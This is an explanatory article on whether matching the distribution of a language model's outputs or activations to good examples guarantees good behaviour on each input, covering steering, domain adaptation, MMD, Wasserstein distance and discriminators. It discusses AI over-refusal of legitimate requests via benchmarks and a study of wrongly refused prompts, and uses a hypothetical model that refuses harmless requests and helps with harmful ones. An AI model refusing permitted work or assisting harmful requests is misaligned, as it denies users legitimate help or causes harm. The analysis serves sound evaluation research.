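# Does matching the distribution of good behaviour guarantee good behaviour on each input?

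## The question and the ideas it rests on

Distribution matching is a family of machine-learning methods that change a model, or the numbers it computes internally, until one population of outputs or internal numbers has the same statistical distribution as another. Researchers have used these methods for more than a decade to adapt image and text classifiers to new kinds of data. More recently, they have applied the same idea to language models to make them less toxic or more truthful. In this newer use, the population to imitate, called the reference population, consists of examples of good behaviour. Researchers hope that a model whose internals resemble those examples will behave equally well.

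A match of this kind describes a model's outputs as a whole, though, and the person using the model cares about each request. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, 50 harmless ones that it should answer and 50 harmful ones that it should refuse. A well-behaved model gives 50 answers and 50 refusals. An inverted model, which refuses the harmless requests and helps with the harmful ones, also gives 50 answers and 50 refusals, so its outputs match the good distribution perfectly even though it handles every request wrongly.

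### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

| Requests | Well-behaved model: answers | Well-behaved model: refusals | Inverted model: answers | Inverted model: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmless | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 harmful | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The marginal distribution of a quantity is its distribution taken alone. For the models' responses, this is the bottom row of totals, which is the same for both models. A conditional distribution is the distribution of one quantity among cases that share a value of another. Given a harmless request, for example, the well-behaved model answers 100% of the time and the inverted model 0%. The joint distribution covers both quantities together, so here it is the full grid of request types against responses.

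Summing the rows and columns of the joint distribution gives the marginals, but the marginals don't determine the joint distribution. If 50 of 100 requests are harmless and 50 of the 100 get an answer, the number of harmless requests that get an answer can be anything from 0 to 50. There are roughly 10^29 ways to assign 50 answers and 50 refusals to the 100 requests, and only the one that answers all 50 harmless requests is right.

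People who test chatbots for needless refusals have had to deal with this problem. A model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the 250 safe prompts in *XSTest* (2023), so the test also includes 200 unsafe prompts as direct contrasts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports separate refusal rates for 1,539 prompts that deserve a refusal and 1,539 that deserve an answer. These rates are conditional on the type of prompt, so the inverted model would fail on both.

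A single overall rate can mislead with real models too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, each describing the same kind of task with a benign, borderline or "dual-use" target protein (usable for harm as well as research). The share of prompts that a model refused outright ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model that best separated the risk levels, Grok 4.20, ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Separation was measured with Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct ones. The risk levels come from official lists of pathogens and toxins, not from a judgement on each prompt, so J here measures agreement with those lists. The well-behaved model above would score 1 and the inverted model −1, although both refuse half of what they receive. Claude Opus 4.7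 scored 65% lower on J than earlier versions without catching more of the dual-use requests.

### What a representation is

So far we have discussed matching the model's visible responses, but the methods at issue mostly work inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The list at a given layer and position in the text is called a representation, an activation or a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

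A point's position carries information about the input. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave this model five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, and recorded its representations. From the sixth layer on, a simple classifier could identify the task from the representations alone with 99% accuracy.

The example of the 100 requests also applies to representations. Suppose the well-behaved model's representations form two clouds of 50 points, one leading to answers and the other to refusals. The inverted model can produce the same two clouds, but with the harmful requests in the cloud that leads to answers. Researchers compare such populations with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD, a distance based on average features), optimal transport (the way of moving one population onto the other with the least total movement) or a discriminator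 (a network that learns to tell the two apart). All three would find a perfect match here because none of them takes into account which request produced which point.

Maskey and colleagues also studied a version of the problem that occurs in practice. They distinguish correct refusals of harmful requests from incorrect refusals of legitimate ones, such as a request to analyse the sentiment of a sentence about killing. The two kinds of refusal look alike as responses. Inside the model, the wrongly refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task, rather than in a region of their own. A classifier could still detect some difference between them in the middle layers, so the information is present, but it is fine-grained compared with the differences between tasks. The study covered only one small model and a handful of tasks, but it suggests that two populations can have much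 the same broad shape while the model responds wrongly to some of their members.

### Domain adaptation

The practice of matching representations developed in domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled examples from one source of data (the source domain) and wants good predictions on another (the target domain), which has no labels. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of using film reviews labelled as positive or negative to help classify unlabelled book reviews. A classifier trained only on film reviews may rely on features that are of little use for book reviews.

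Their remedy was to train the representation to help one classifier predict whether a review was positive while preventing another from telling whether the review concerned a film or a book. The reasoning was that if nothing in the representation reveals the domain, book reviews present the sentiment classifier with the same population of points on which it already does well, so its low error should carry over. The approach drew on an earlier theorem that bounds the target error by the source error, a measure of how far apart the two populations are, and some further terms. Training can reduce the first two. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) described minimising the difference between source and target features as the main strategy for targets without labels.

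Matching often worked. Ganin and colleagues reported the best results of the time on standard sentiment and image benchmarks. But Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that a perfect match and a small source error can still leave a large error on the target, because source and target points that coincide can have different correct labels.

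The same gap appears in image translation, in a form even closer to the 100 requests. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained to turn horses into zebras using a collection of pictures of each, with no matched pairs. A discriminator pushed the outputs, as a population, to look like real zebra pictures. The paper points out that this cannot ensure that a given input gets the right output, since infinitely many mappings produce the same population of outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore also required that translating a picture there and back return the original. This helps against mappings that send many pictures to one, but not against a consistent swap. If 2s and 9s are equally common, a network that turns every handwritten 2 into a printed 9, and every 9 into a 2, passes the round trip as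 long as the return network swaps them back.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes such swaps as the general situation for continuous data. It also proves that one known pair of input and correct output is enough to single out the right mapping, provided that each input feature influences only a limited set of output features, in a pattern the paper specifies. An older remedy is to match several conditional distributions instead of one marginal. For the 100 requests, that would mean comparing responses to harmless requests with good responses to harmless requests, and doing the same for the harmful ones. The inverted model would fail this comparison, but somebody has to label the requests as harmless or harmful first.

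The same issue arises in decisions about people. Statistical parity requires that the people a bank or university accepts have the same demographic make-up as the population. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, showed that an institution can meet this requirement and still treat individuals blatantly unfairly, for instance by deliberately picking the wrong members of a minority. They proposed that similar individuals should get similar treatment, which requires a measure of how similar people are for the task at hand. Like the known pair and the labelled requests, that measure provides information about individual cases that matching the populations does not.

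### Steering and representation editing

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights (the parameters it learned in training). The most common method, as *One Vector or Many?* (2026) describes it, starts with two sets of examples, one that expresses a concept and one that does not. The developer calculates the difference between the two sets' average activations (the difference of means) and adds a multiple of it to the model's hidden states as it writes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than further training and takes little compute to run.

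Representation editing is the broader term, and it includes lasting changes to the weights. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A developer collects a model's activations while it follows instructions to be honest and while it follows instructions to lie, then takes the difference as a direction for honesty. The developer then trains a small add-on to the network that moves activations further along that direction, so the shift no longer has to be applied by hand.

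Steering is closely linked to domain adaptation, although nothing above mentions distributions. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) treat a steering function as a map that moves the representations of one concept towards those of another, for example from toxic to non-toxic text. They proved that among maps of a simple kind, the smallest change that makes the two averages equal is to add the difference of means. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) start from a source and a target population of activations, and show that most earlier steering methods amount to moving the source's average onto the target's. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) call steering a "distribution alignment problem" in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*.

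In this analogy, the toxic examples correspond to the book reviews, the non-toxic ones to the film reviews, and the remaining layers of the network to the sentiment classifier, because they turn the shifted representation into behaviour. The analogy is imperfect, since adding one vector matches only the averages and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. Also, some methods in the survey by Wehner and colleagues search directly for a change that produces the desired outputs, without comparing two populations. Where a method does fit the analogy, the question that domain adaptation raised about individual inputs applies to it too.

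### Three strengths of guarantee

"The model behaves well" can mean at least three things, and arguments about distribution matching go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A model is good on average if it responds badly to only a small share of a population of inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how little this can guarantee for one person. A doctor predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and the predictions are correct for 95% of patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are correct for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Likewise, a model that handles 99.9% of a million requests well fails on a thousand, and those may all be of the same kind.

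A much stronger claim is that the model behaves well on almost every input from a fixed population. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions, taken together, have probability zero in that population. If the population is the 100 requests above, each with some chance of turning up, the model has to get all 100 right, but it may do anything with any other request. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes ordinary learning theory as the study of performance under one fixed distribution, on the basis of sampled examples. A guarantee of that kind no longer applies when users start to send something else.

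The claim that behaviour is good on every input does not refer to any population of inputs. It covers requests that nobody has sent, including a string of characters that an attacker composes because no ordinary user would type it.

The inverted model does not meet even the weakest of these claims, so a matched distribution does not by itself guarantee good behaviour on any given input, or even on average. It does guarantee good behaviour on almost every input from a fixed population if the match is exact, the matched quantity alone determines whether behaviour is good, the reference population contains no bad behaviour, and the inputs in use stay the same. Even then, it does not guarantee good behaviour on every possible input.

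## Three ways to measure whether two distributions match

The guarantee at the end of the previous section requires an exact match between two populations. Developers can't observe a match directly, so they calculate a number from samples of each population. What they can conclude from a zero or small value depends on how they calculate it. Work on matching representations mostly uses three measures: maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, and how well a trained discriminator can tell the two populations apart.

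One small example illustrates all three measures. Half of population P sits at −1 on a line and the other half at +1, while all of population Q sits at 0. The two populations have the same average, 0, but no points in common. A developer who steers P toward Q by adding the difference of their means would add zero and leave P unchanged.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares the averages of many features at once. A feature is any number calculated from a point, such as its position x or its square x². The average position is 0 in both populations, but the average square is 1 in P and 0 in Q, so MMD detects the difference if x² is one of its features.

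In practice nobody writes out the features. A kernel, k(x, y), takes their place by scoring how similar two points are. Behind every valid kernel stands a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and the score is the sum of the products of the two points' features. The formula for MMD needs only the scores. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give it in a form equivalent to

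$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each population, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. For identical populations the three averages are equal and cancel out.

The linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, has position as its only feature, so MMD² is the squared difference between the two means, which is 0 in the example. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x−y)²/2), gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Two draws from P coincide half the time (score 1) and otherwise lie 2 apart (score 0.1353), for an average of 0.5677. Two draws from Q always coincide and score 1. A draw from P and a draw from Q always lie 1 apart and score 0.6065. MMD² is therefore 0.5677 + 1 − 2 ×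 0.6065, or about 0.355.

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only for identical distributions. Liu and Gandy list the Gaussian kernel as characteristic and the linear kernel as not. The kernel (1 + xy)² falls between the two. Its features include both x and x², and it gives an MMD² of 1 in the example, but it would give 0 for any two populations on a line with the same mean and variance, even if their shapes differ. An MMD of zero means that the averages of the kernel's features agree, which guarantees identical distributions only if the kernel is characteristic.

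In *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, Peyré (2025) describes MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions in a class that the kernel defines. A small but nonzero MMD therefore limits how far the average of any function in that class can differ, and the limit is tighter for functions that vary gently. A function with a sudden jump, such as one that equals 1 where the model refuses and 0 where it answers, lies outside the class for a Gaussian kernel, so a small MMD doesn't directly limit how far its average can differ.

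MMD² also depends on the width σ of the kernel exp(−(x−y)²/2σ²). For the same P and Q, MMD² is about 0.00007 when σ is 10 and about 1.5 when σ is 0.1. According to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026), a common choice is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of sample points.

### The Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport treats the two populations as piles of mass and works out the cheapest way to turn one into the other. A coupling is a plan for doing so. It states how much of the mass at each point of P goes to each point of Q, so that all of P's mass leaves and exactly Q's distribution arrives. In the terms of the previous section, it is a joint distribution with P and Q as its marginals. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance travelled under the cheapest coupling:

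$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert$$

Other versions raise the distances to a power p before averaging and take the p-th root at the end.

Only one coupling is possible in the example, because all of P's mass has to go to 0. Both halves move a distance of 1, so W₁ is 1. Usually more than one coupling is possible. If P were split evenly between 0 and 10, and Q between 1 and 11, sending 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 would move the mass an average distance of 1, while sending 0 to 11 and 10 to 1 would move it an average of 10. W₁ is the smaller average, 1.

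Peyré proves that the Wasserstein distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so it avoids the linear kernel's problem. But the optimal coupling pairs points by distance alone. The well-behaved and inverted models produce matching clouds of points, so the optimal coupling leaves every point where it is and the distance is zero, even though each harmful request in one model is paired with a harmless request in the other.

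A small W₁ is easier to interpret than a small MMD. W₁ is the largest difference between the two populations' averages for any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the example, |x| is such a function, with an average of 1 in P and 0 in Q. So if a score changes by at most K per unit of distance, its average differs between the two populations by at most K × W₁. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to bound the target error in domain adaptation. The target error is at most the source error plus 2K × W₁, plus further terms that a match between the two populations does not control.

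All of this concerns averages. For example, W₁ is 0.1 whether every point has to move by 0.1 or one point in a thousand has to move by 100 and the rest stay where they are.

#### Entropic regularisation and Sinkhorn iterations

With n sample points from each population, a coupling is an n-by-n table, and finding the one with the lowest transport cost is slow for large n. Entropic regularisation makes the problem easier by favouring couplings that spread mass over many pairs. The developer minimises the transport cost minus ε times the table's entropy, which measures how evenly the mass is spread. A larger ε favours more even spreading.

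Each entry in the best table is then exp(−cost/ε), which is larger for low-cost pairs, multiplied by one factor for its row and one for its column. To find these factors, Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales the rows until they sum to the masses in P, which throws off the column sums, then rescales the columns until they sum to the masses in Q, which throws off the row sums by a little less. It repeats these steps until both fit. Peyré credits the method's popularity in machine learning partly to its use of matrix multiplication at each step, which graphics processors do quickly. Abdullaev and colleagues run it on language-model activations after grouping each population into clusters, so their table needs one row per cluster instead of one per activation.

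Regularisation introduces a bias. If two identical populations are each split equally between 0 and 1, no mass needs to move, but the Sinkhorn table still moves about 27% of it with ε = 1 and less than 0.01% with ε = 0.1. The regularised cost is therefore not zero at a perfect match, and *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that with squared distances it isn't a true measure of distance. The usual correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half the cost of transporting each population to itself. The result is zero only when the distributions are equal.

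### Adversarial alignment

The remaining approach trains a network to tell the two populations apart and treats its failure as evidence of a match. The domain-adversarial networks of Ganin and colleagues consist of an encoder that turns each input into a representation, a task head that makes the useful prediction from that representation, and a discriminator that uses it to guess which domain the input came from. Training repeats the following steps.

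1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
2. The task head predicts labels for the source inputs, and the program calculates its error. Target inputs play no part here because they have no labels.
3. The discriminator guesses the domain of every representation, and the program calculates that error too.
4. The program updates all three parts. It changes the task head to lower the task error and the discriminator to lower the discriminator's error. It changes the encoder to lower the task error and *raise* the discriminator's error.

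The encoder and the discriminator thus need opposite updates from the same error. To provide them, Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the two. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the error. The program calculates these backwards from the output. The reversal layer passes representations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by a negative number on the way back. An ordinary training step then both improves the discriminator and makes the encoder's representations harder for it to classify. The size of the negative number sets how much matching counts relative to the task.

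Other versions alternate the updates. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues update the discriminator several times on each batch before they update the task head and the encoder. Their discriminator outputs a score instead of a guess, and a penalty discourages the score from changing too fast as the representation changes. Together, the score and the penalty make the training approximate the Wasserstein distance, through the test functions described above.

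#### What a discriminator's failure certifies

A discriminator can only apply the rules that its design allows. Zhao and colleagues use a divergence that makes this explicit. For a class H of yes-or-no rules, it is the largest difference between the populations in how often a rule gives "yes":

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\bigl|P(h=1)-Q(h=1)\bigr|$$

With P at −1 and +1 and Q at 0, the divergence depends on H. If H contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no", the divergence is 0, as it would be for any pair of populations. If H contains rules with a single cut-off, such as "x is above −0.5", the best of them holds for all of Q and half of P, so the divergence is 0.5. If H contains intervals, the rule "x is between −0.5 and 0.5" separates the populations perfectly, so the divergence is 1. On an equal mix of the two populations, the best discriminators in these three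 classes would correctly classify 50%, 75% and 100% of points by origin.

A zero therefore means that no rule in H separates the populations. They may still differ unless H is rich enough, for instance because it contains every possible rule. Peyré similarly notes that restricting the search to one kind of neural network gives a lower bound on the full divergence. Training adds a further gap because it may not find the best rule the network can represent. When a discriminator does no better than chance, a larger one, or the same one retrained from scratch, may still tell the populations apart.

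According to the theorem behind domain adaptation, how rich H has to be depends on the task head. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state the theorem in terms of how often two possible task heads disagree. If each pair disagrees about as often in one domain as in the other, and some single head does well on both domains, then a head with a low source error also has a low target error. The discriminator therefore has to be able to recognise any region where two possible task heads disagree. In steering, the task head is the rest of the language model, so a discriminator with one or two layers would be much too weak by this standard.

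#### The same example at different scales

Moving the halves of P closer to 0 or further away shows how differently the measures behave.

| Measure | P at −0.1 and +0.1 | P at −1 and +1 | P at −10 and +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD², linear kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | 0.00007 | 0.355 | 1.5 |
| Wasserstein distance W₁ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Divergence for rules with one cut-off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
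| Divergence for intervals | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Wasserstein distance tracks the size of the gap exactly, while the Gaussian MMD does so only over a certain range. The discriminator's divergence doesn't change with the size of the gap at all. This makes training harder, because a discriminator that already separates the populations perfectly gives the encoder little indication of whether it is getting closer. Peyré notes that the loss of the original generative adversarial networks, the image generators that made this kind of contest popular, has the same weakness when the populations don't overlap.

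The insensitivity can be an advantage, though, for judging a finished match. If the network's later layers switch from answering to refusing at 0.05, the populations in the left-hand column lead to different behaviour, but a Gaussian MMD² of 0.00007 does not reveal the difference.

### What a sample of activations can establish

So far the populations were known exactly. A developer has perhaps a few thousand activations from each, and each activation has thousands of dimensions.

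Failing to find a difference between two populations does not show that they match, although this is a common inference. As Liu and Gandy explain, the test may have had too little data to find the difference. With enough data, such a test nearly always rejects a match, because no two real populations are exactly equal. Liu and Gandy propose equivalence tests instead, in which the developer picks a margin θ and assumes that the MMD is at least θ unless there is strong evidence that it is smaller. Rejecting that assumption is positive evidence of an approximate match, with a known risk of error. In their simulations, a version based on a normal approximation could exceed its stated risk of error when the margin was small. A version based on resampling kept closer to its stated risk but was less likely to detect a real match.

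#### Transport in thousands of dimensions

The Wasserstein distance is the hardest of the three to estimate in high dimensions. Suppose that activations have 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and that each coordinate independently follows a standard normal distribution. Two random activations then lie about 90 units apart, and hardly any pair is much closer. If a developer draws two samples of 1,000 activations from this population, every point in one sample is far from every point in the other, so the estimated distance is close to 90 even though the true distance is 0. Shifting one population by 10 standard deviations along one coordinate would raise the estimate by less than 1%.

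Taking more samples barely helps in high dimensions. In d dimensions, for d above 2, the worst-case error of the estimated W₁ shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, a factor of about 10^1233 for 4,096 dimensions. Peyré also proves that no method of reconstructing a distribution from samples can beat this rate without further assumptions. The distance itself can be much easier to estimate when the two populations clearly differ, but the problem is worst when they are nearly equal, which is the goal of distribution matching.

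Real activations may need fewer samples than this if they lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, because the number needed then depends on the dimension of the surface. With 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples, but a suitable estimator can reduce that factor to about 2,000 if the density is also smooth. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) shows how to estimate this intrinsic dimension together with the distance, by comparing transport costs at two sample sizes.

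Regularisation can also remove the dimension from the convergence rate. For a fixed ε, the error of the Sinkhorn divergence shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. *Sparse Regularized Optimal Transport without Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proved the same rate for penalties other than entropy. Andrade, Peyré and Poon (2026), in *Sample complexity of unbalanced entropic OT*, bounded the error of both the coupling and its transport cost, in a setting that also allows some mass to appear or disappear during transport. But these results apply to regularised approximations. A developer who wants the exact distance has to make ε small, and the known guarantees then weaken quickly: in 20 dimensions, halving a small ε multiplies Peyré's bound on the sampling error by about 2^27, or 134 million. He calls the bound conservative, so the true increase may be much smaller.

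Sliced Wasserstein distances avoid the problem by projecting both populations onto random lines and averaging the one-dimensional distances. Their sampling error doesn't grow with the dimension either. But a random line in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction, so a shift of 1 unit shows up as a distance of about 0.012.

#### Kernels and discriminators in thousands of dimensions

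For MMD with a Gaussian kernel and n points from each population, the average error of the standard estimate is at most 2/√n in any number of dimensions, or 0.063 for 1,000 points. But the true MMD shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In the normal example with 4,096 coordinates, the median heuristic sets σ to about 90. Shifting one population by one standard deviation along one coordinate then gives a true MMD of only 0.009, and bringing the guaranteed error below that takes more than 50,000 points from each population. A much narrower kernel doesn't help. With σ = 1, two different points would typically have a similarity of about 10^−1779, so the estimate would consist almost entirely of each point's similarity to itself.

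Statisticians have studied this weakness since at least *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014). *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) reports that if the number of samples grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. This happens because distances between random pairs hardly vary in high dimension when the coordinates are only weakly related, so the average similarity depends almost entirely on the typical distance, which the means and total variances determine. The square root of 4,096 is 64, but the result concerns growth rates, so 64 isn't an exact threshold. With few samples, a kernel that is characteristic in theory may detect little more than a comparison of means would.

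In recent simulations, the result depended heavily on the test and its settings. In some comparisons in *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026), the MMD test performed poorly where other tests did reasonably well. In another, every established test found the difference less than 40% of the time, while the paper's new tests, derived from optimal transport, approached 100% as the dimension grew. The kernel's width matters just as much. In *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025), a simplified MMD test found a difference about 5% of the time when the median heuristic set the width, and up to 74.6% with σ = 100. A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one, so the cruder comparison was more sensitive in this case.

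Discriminators have the opposite problem and find differences that don't exist. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special pattern. Given 2,000 activations from each of two identical populations, a linear discriminator can therefore learn to label all 4,000 correctly. Only its accuracy on fresh activations indicates whether the populations differ. A more flexible discriminator rules out more kinds of difference when it fails, but it also needs more data before its failure or success is informative.

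### A constant representation matches perfectly

Even if a developer could overcome all of these difficulties and establish that the match is exact, the representation might still be useless. Zhao and colleagues give the simplest example, an encoder that maps every input to the same point c. Both populations then consist of c alone. Each average in the MMD formula equals k(c, c), so they cancel. The optimal coupling moves nothing, and even the most powerful discriminator can do no better than chance, because its input is always the same. All three measures are exactly zero, with no sampling error. But the task head also receives c every time, so its output is always the same. With the 100 requests, the model would either answer all of them or refuse all of them, and get 50 wrong.

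The usual training objective in domain adaptation gives some protection against this. Johansson and colleagues write it as the source error plus a multiple of the distance between the populations, and a constant encoder would have a high source error. Milder losses of information are harder to detect. They also prove that passing the inputs through a representation cannot increase the divergence in the theorem above, and cannot lower the minimum error that a single task head can reach on both domains together. Discarding information therefore tends to improve the matching score, and the source error won't show the damage if the lost information matters only for the target domain.

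A small but non-zero Wasserstein distance has a similar weakness. Multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by 0.001 divides the distance by 1,000, but no information is lost, and a task head with weights 1,000 times as large would behave exactly as before. The bound K × W₁ accounts for this rescaling because K rises by the same factor, but W₁ alone does not.

When the reference population is fixed, as it usually is in steering, a constant representation no longer passes, because a single point can't match a spread-out population. But a program could replace each activation with one drawn at random from the reference population. The result would match that population exactly by every measure in this section, yet the model would respond to each request as if it had received some other one. In the example of the 100 requests, it would handle about half of them correctly, which is no better than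 chance.

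## From a matched population to a single input: the argument and its premises

The program at the end of the previous section replaces each activation with a random one from the reference population. It matches that population's distribution exactly, but still handles about half of its requests wrongly. So a match supports a conclusion about individual requests only when combined with other premises. Three more are enough, and the proof takes one line.

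### The argument

Let x be an input and f(x) the quantity that the developer matches, which can be a representation or a complete response. Let D be a population of inputs, P the distribution of f(x) when x comes from D, and Q the reference population. The four premises are:

1. The match is exact: P = Q.
2. Goodness is readable from the matched quantity alone: there is a set B of values such that the model behaves badly on x exactly when f(x) lies in B.
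3. The reference population contains no bad behaviour: Q(B) = 0.
4. The inputs in use come from D.

The proof relies on the definition of a push-forward, the distribution that results when a function moves every point of a population. As *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) puts it in general form, the mass that ends up in a set equals the mass of the points that the function sends there. Therefore

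$$D(\{x : f(x)\in B\}) = P(B) = Q(B) = 0$$

The first equality follows from the definition of the push-forward, the second from the exact match, and the third from the clean reference population. Because f(x) shows whether behaviour is good, the set on the left contains exactly the inputs on which the model behaves badly. Inputs in use come from D and fall into that set with probability zero, so the model behaves well on almost every input from D. If the model words its replies partly at random, x includes the random draws.

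The proof requires only that P put no mass where Q puts none. An exact match also requires the model to reproduce the reference proportions, which the conclusion doesn't need. A model that gives the same harmless reply to everything would meet the weaker condition, as long as that reply makes up some share of the reference population, but it would fail any good test of a match.

Even if f(x) determines whether behaviour is good, developers may not know how to recognise the values in B. If they did, a program could inspect each f(x) and block those in B, even for inputs from outside D, and there would be no need to match populations. A developer who has ten thousand good examples but no reliable test for bad ones can still try to match the examples. The argument is most useful in that situation, but such a developer also has little means of checking that the reference population is free of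 bad behaviour.

### Dropping one premise at a time

Suppose a developer wants a model that never insults anyone. The model receives 100 equally likely requests, and the reference population consists of 60 short polite replies and 40 long polite ones. Suppose also that you can tell whether a reply is an insult without seeing the request. The first row of the table shows the case where all four premises hold, and each later row drops one of them.

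| Premise dropped | Reference population | Model's replies | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 short, 40 long | 60 short, 40 long | No request gets an insult |
| Exact match | 60 short, 40 long | 60 short, 39 long, 1 insult | One request gets an insult every time |
| Goodness readable from the reply | 60 short, 40 long | 60 short, 40 long | Up to 80 replies have the wrong length |
| No bad behaviour in the reference population | 60 short, 39 long, 1 insult | 60 short, 39 long, 1 insult | One request gets an insult every time |
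| Unchanged inputs | 60 short, 40 long | 60 short, 40 long | A 101st request gets an insult |

In the third row, whether a reply is good now depends on the request, because 60 requests need a short reply and 40 need a long one. The model can give short replies to all 40 requests that need long ones, and long replies to 40 of the 60 that need short ones.

If the reference population includes an insult, a model that matches it exactly must also produce one. Matching does not determine which request gets it, so a joking insult that was fine among friends in the reference data may go to someone who has just described a bereavement.

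In the last row, the match is as good as before, but it never covered the new request. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how far the inputs change, which a later section discusses.

Readability is easy to overlook because each output can look good by itself. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained a network of the horse-to-zebra type to convert one kind of MRI brain scan into another. When the target collection contained only healthy brains, the network removed tumours from patients' scans. When it contained only brains with tumours, the network added them to healthy ones. A realistic scan of a healthy brain fits the first collection but is a dangerous output for a patient with a tumour, and no one can tell from the output alone which patient it belongs to. Cohen and colleagues call their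 example a caricature because they chose target collections that were plainly unsuitable for the patients.

As a remedy, they also tested showing the discriminator the original scan together with the converted one. Training then matches the joint distribution of the two scans, so the correctness of the conversion can be read from the pair. The classifier they used in place of a doctor gave more stable results on these outputs. This method requires real pairs, with both kinds of scan for the same patient. The counterexamples from domain adaptation, where coinciding points have different correct labels, also violate the readability premise.

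### How much accuracy can vary when the totals match

When the right response depends on the request and the match covers only the responses, the totals still impose some limits. Let r be the share of requests that the model should refuse, s the share that it does refuse, and h the share that belongs to both. Then r − h of the requests are harmful and get an answer, while s − h are harmless and get a refusal. Accuracy is whatever remains:

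$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(r-h)-(s-h) = 1-r-s+2h$$

The overlap h cannot exceed the smaller of r and s. If r and s add up to more than 1, they have to overlap by at least the excess. So

$$\max(0,\ r+s-1)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \min(r,\ s)$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the general theorem, from 1951, which applies the same limits to any two quantities with known marginals, for every pair of cut-off values. The upper limit is reached when both quantities rank the cases in the same order, and the lower limit when they rank them in opposite orders. Because both limits can be reached, narrowing the range requires further information. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) constructs joint distributions that reach the limits even when some cases lack one of the two measurements.

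If the model refuses exactly the right share, s equals r, and accuracy can lie anywhere from |1 − 2r| to 1.

| Share that should be refused (r) | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy if the model refuses the same share at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 58% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% |
| 1% | 98% | 98.02% |

At r = 10%, a matched refusal rate guarantees an accuracy of at least 80%. In the worst case, out of 100 requests, the model answers all 10 harmful ones, refuses 10 harmless ones, and gets the other 80 right only because most requests are harmless. This is barely worse than refusing 10 requests at random. As harmful requests become rarer, the guaranteed accuracy rises towards 100%, but the model may still answer every harmful request.

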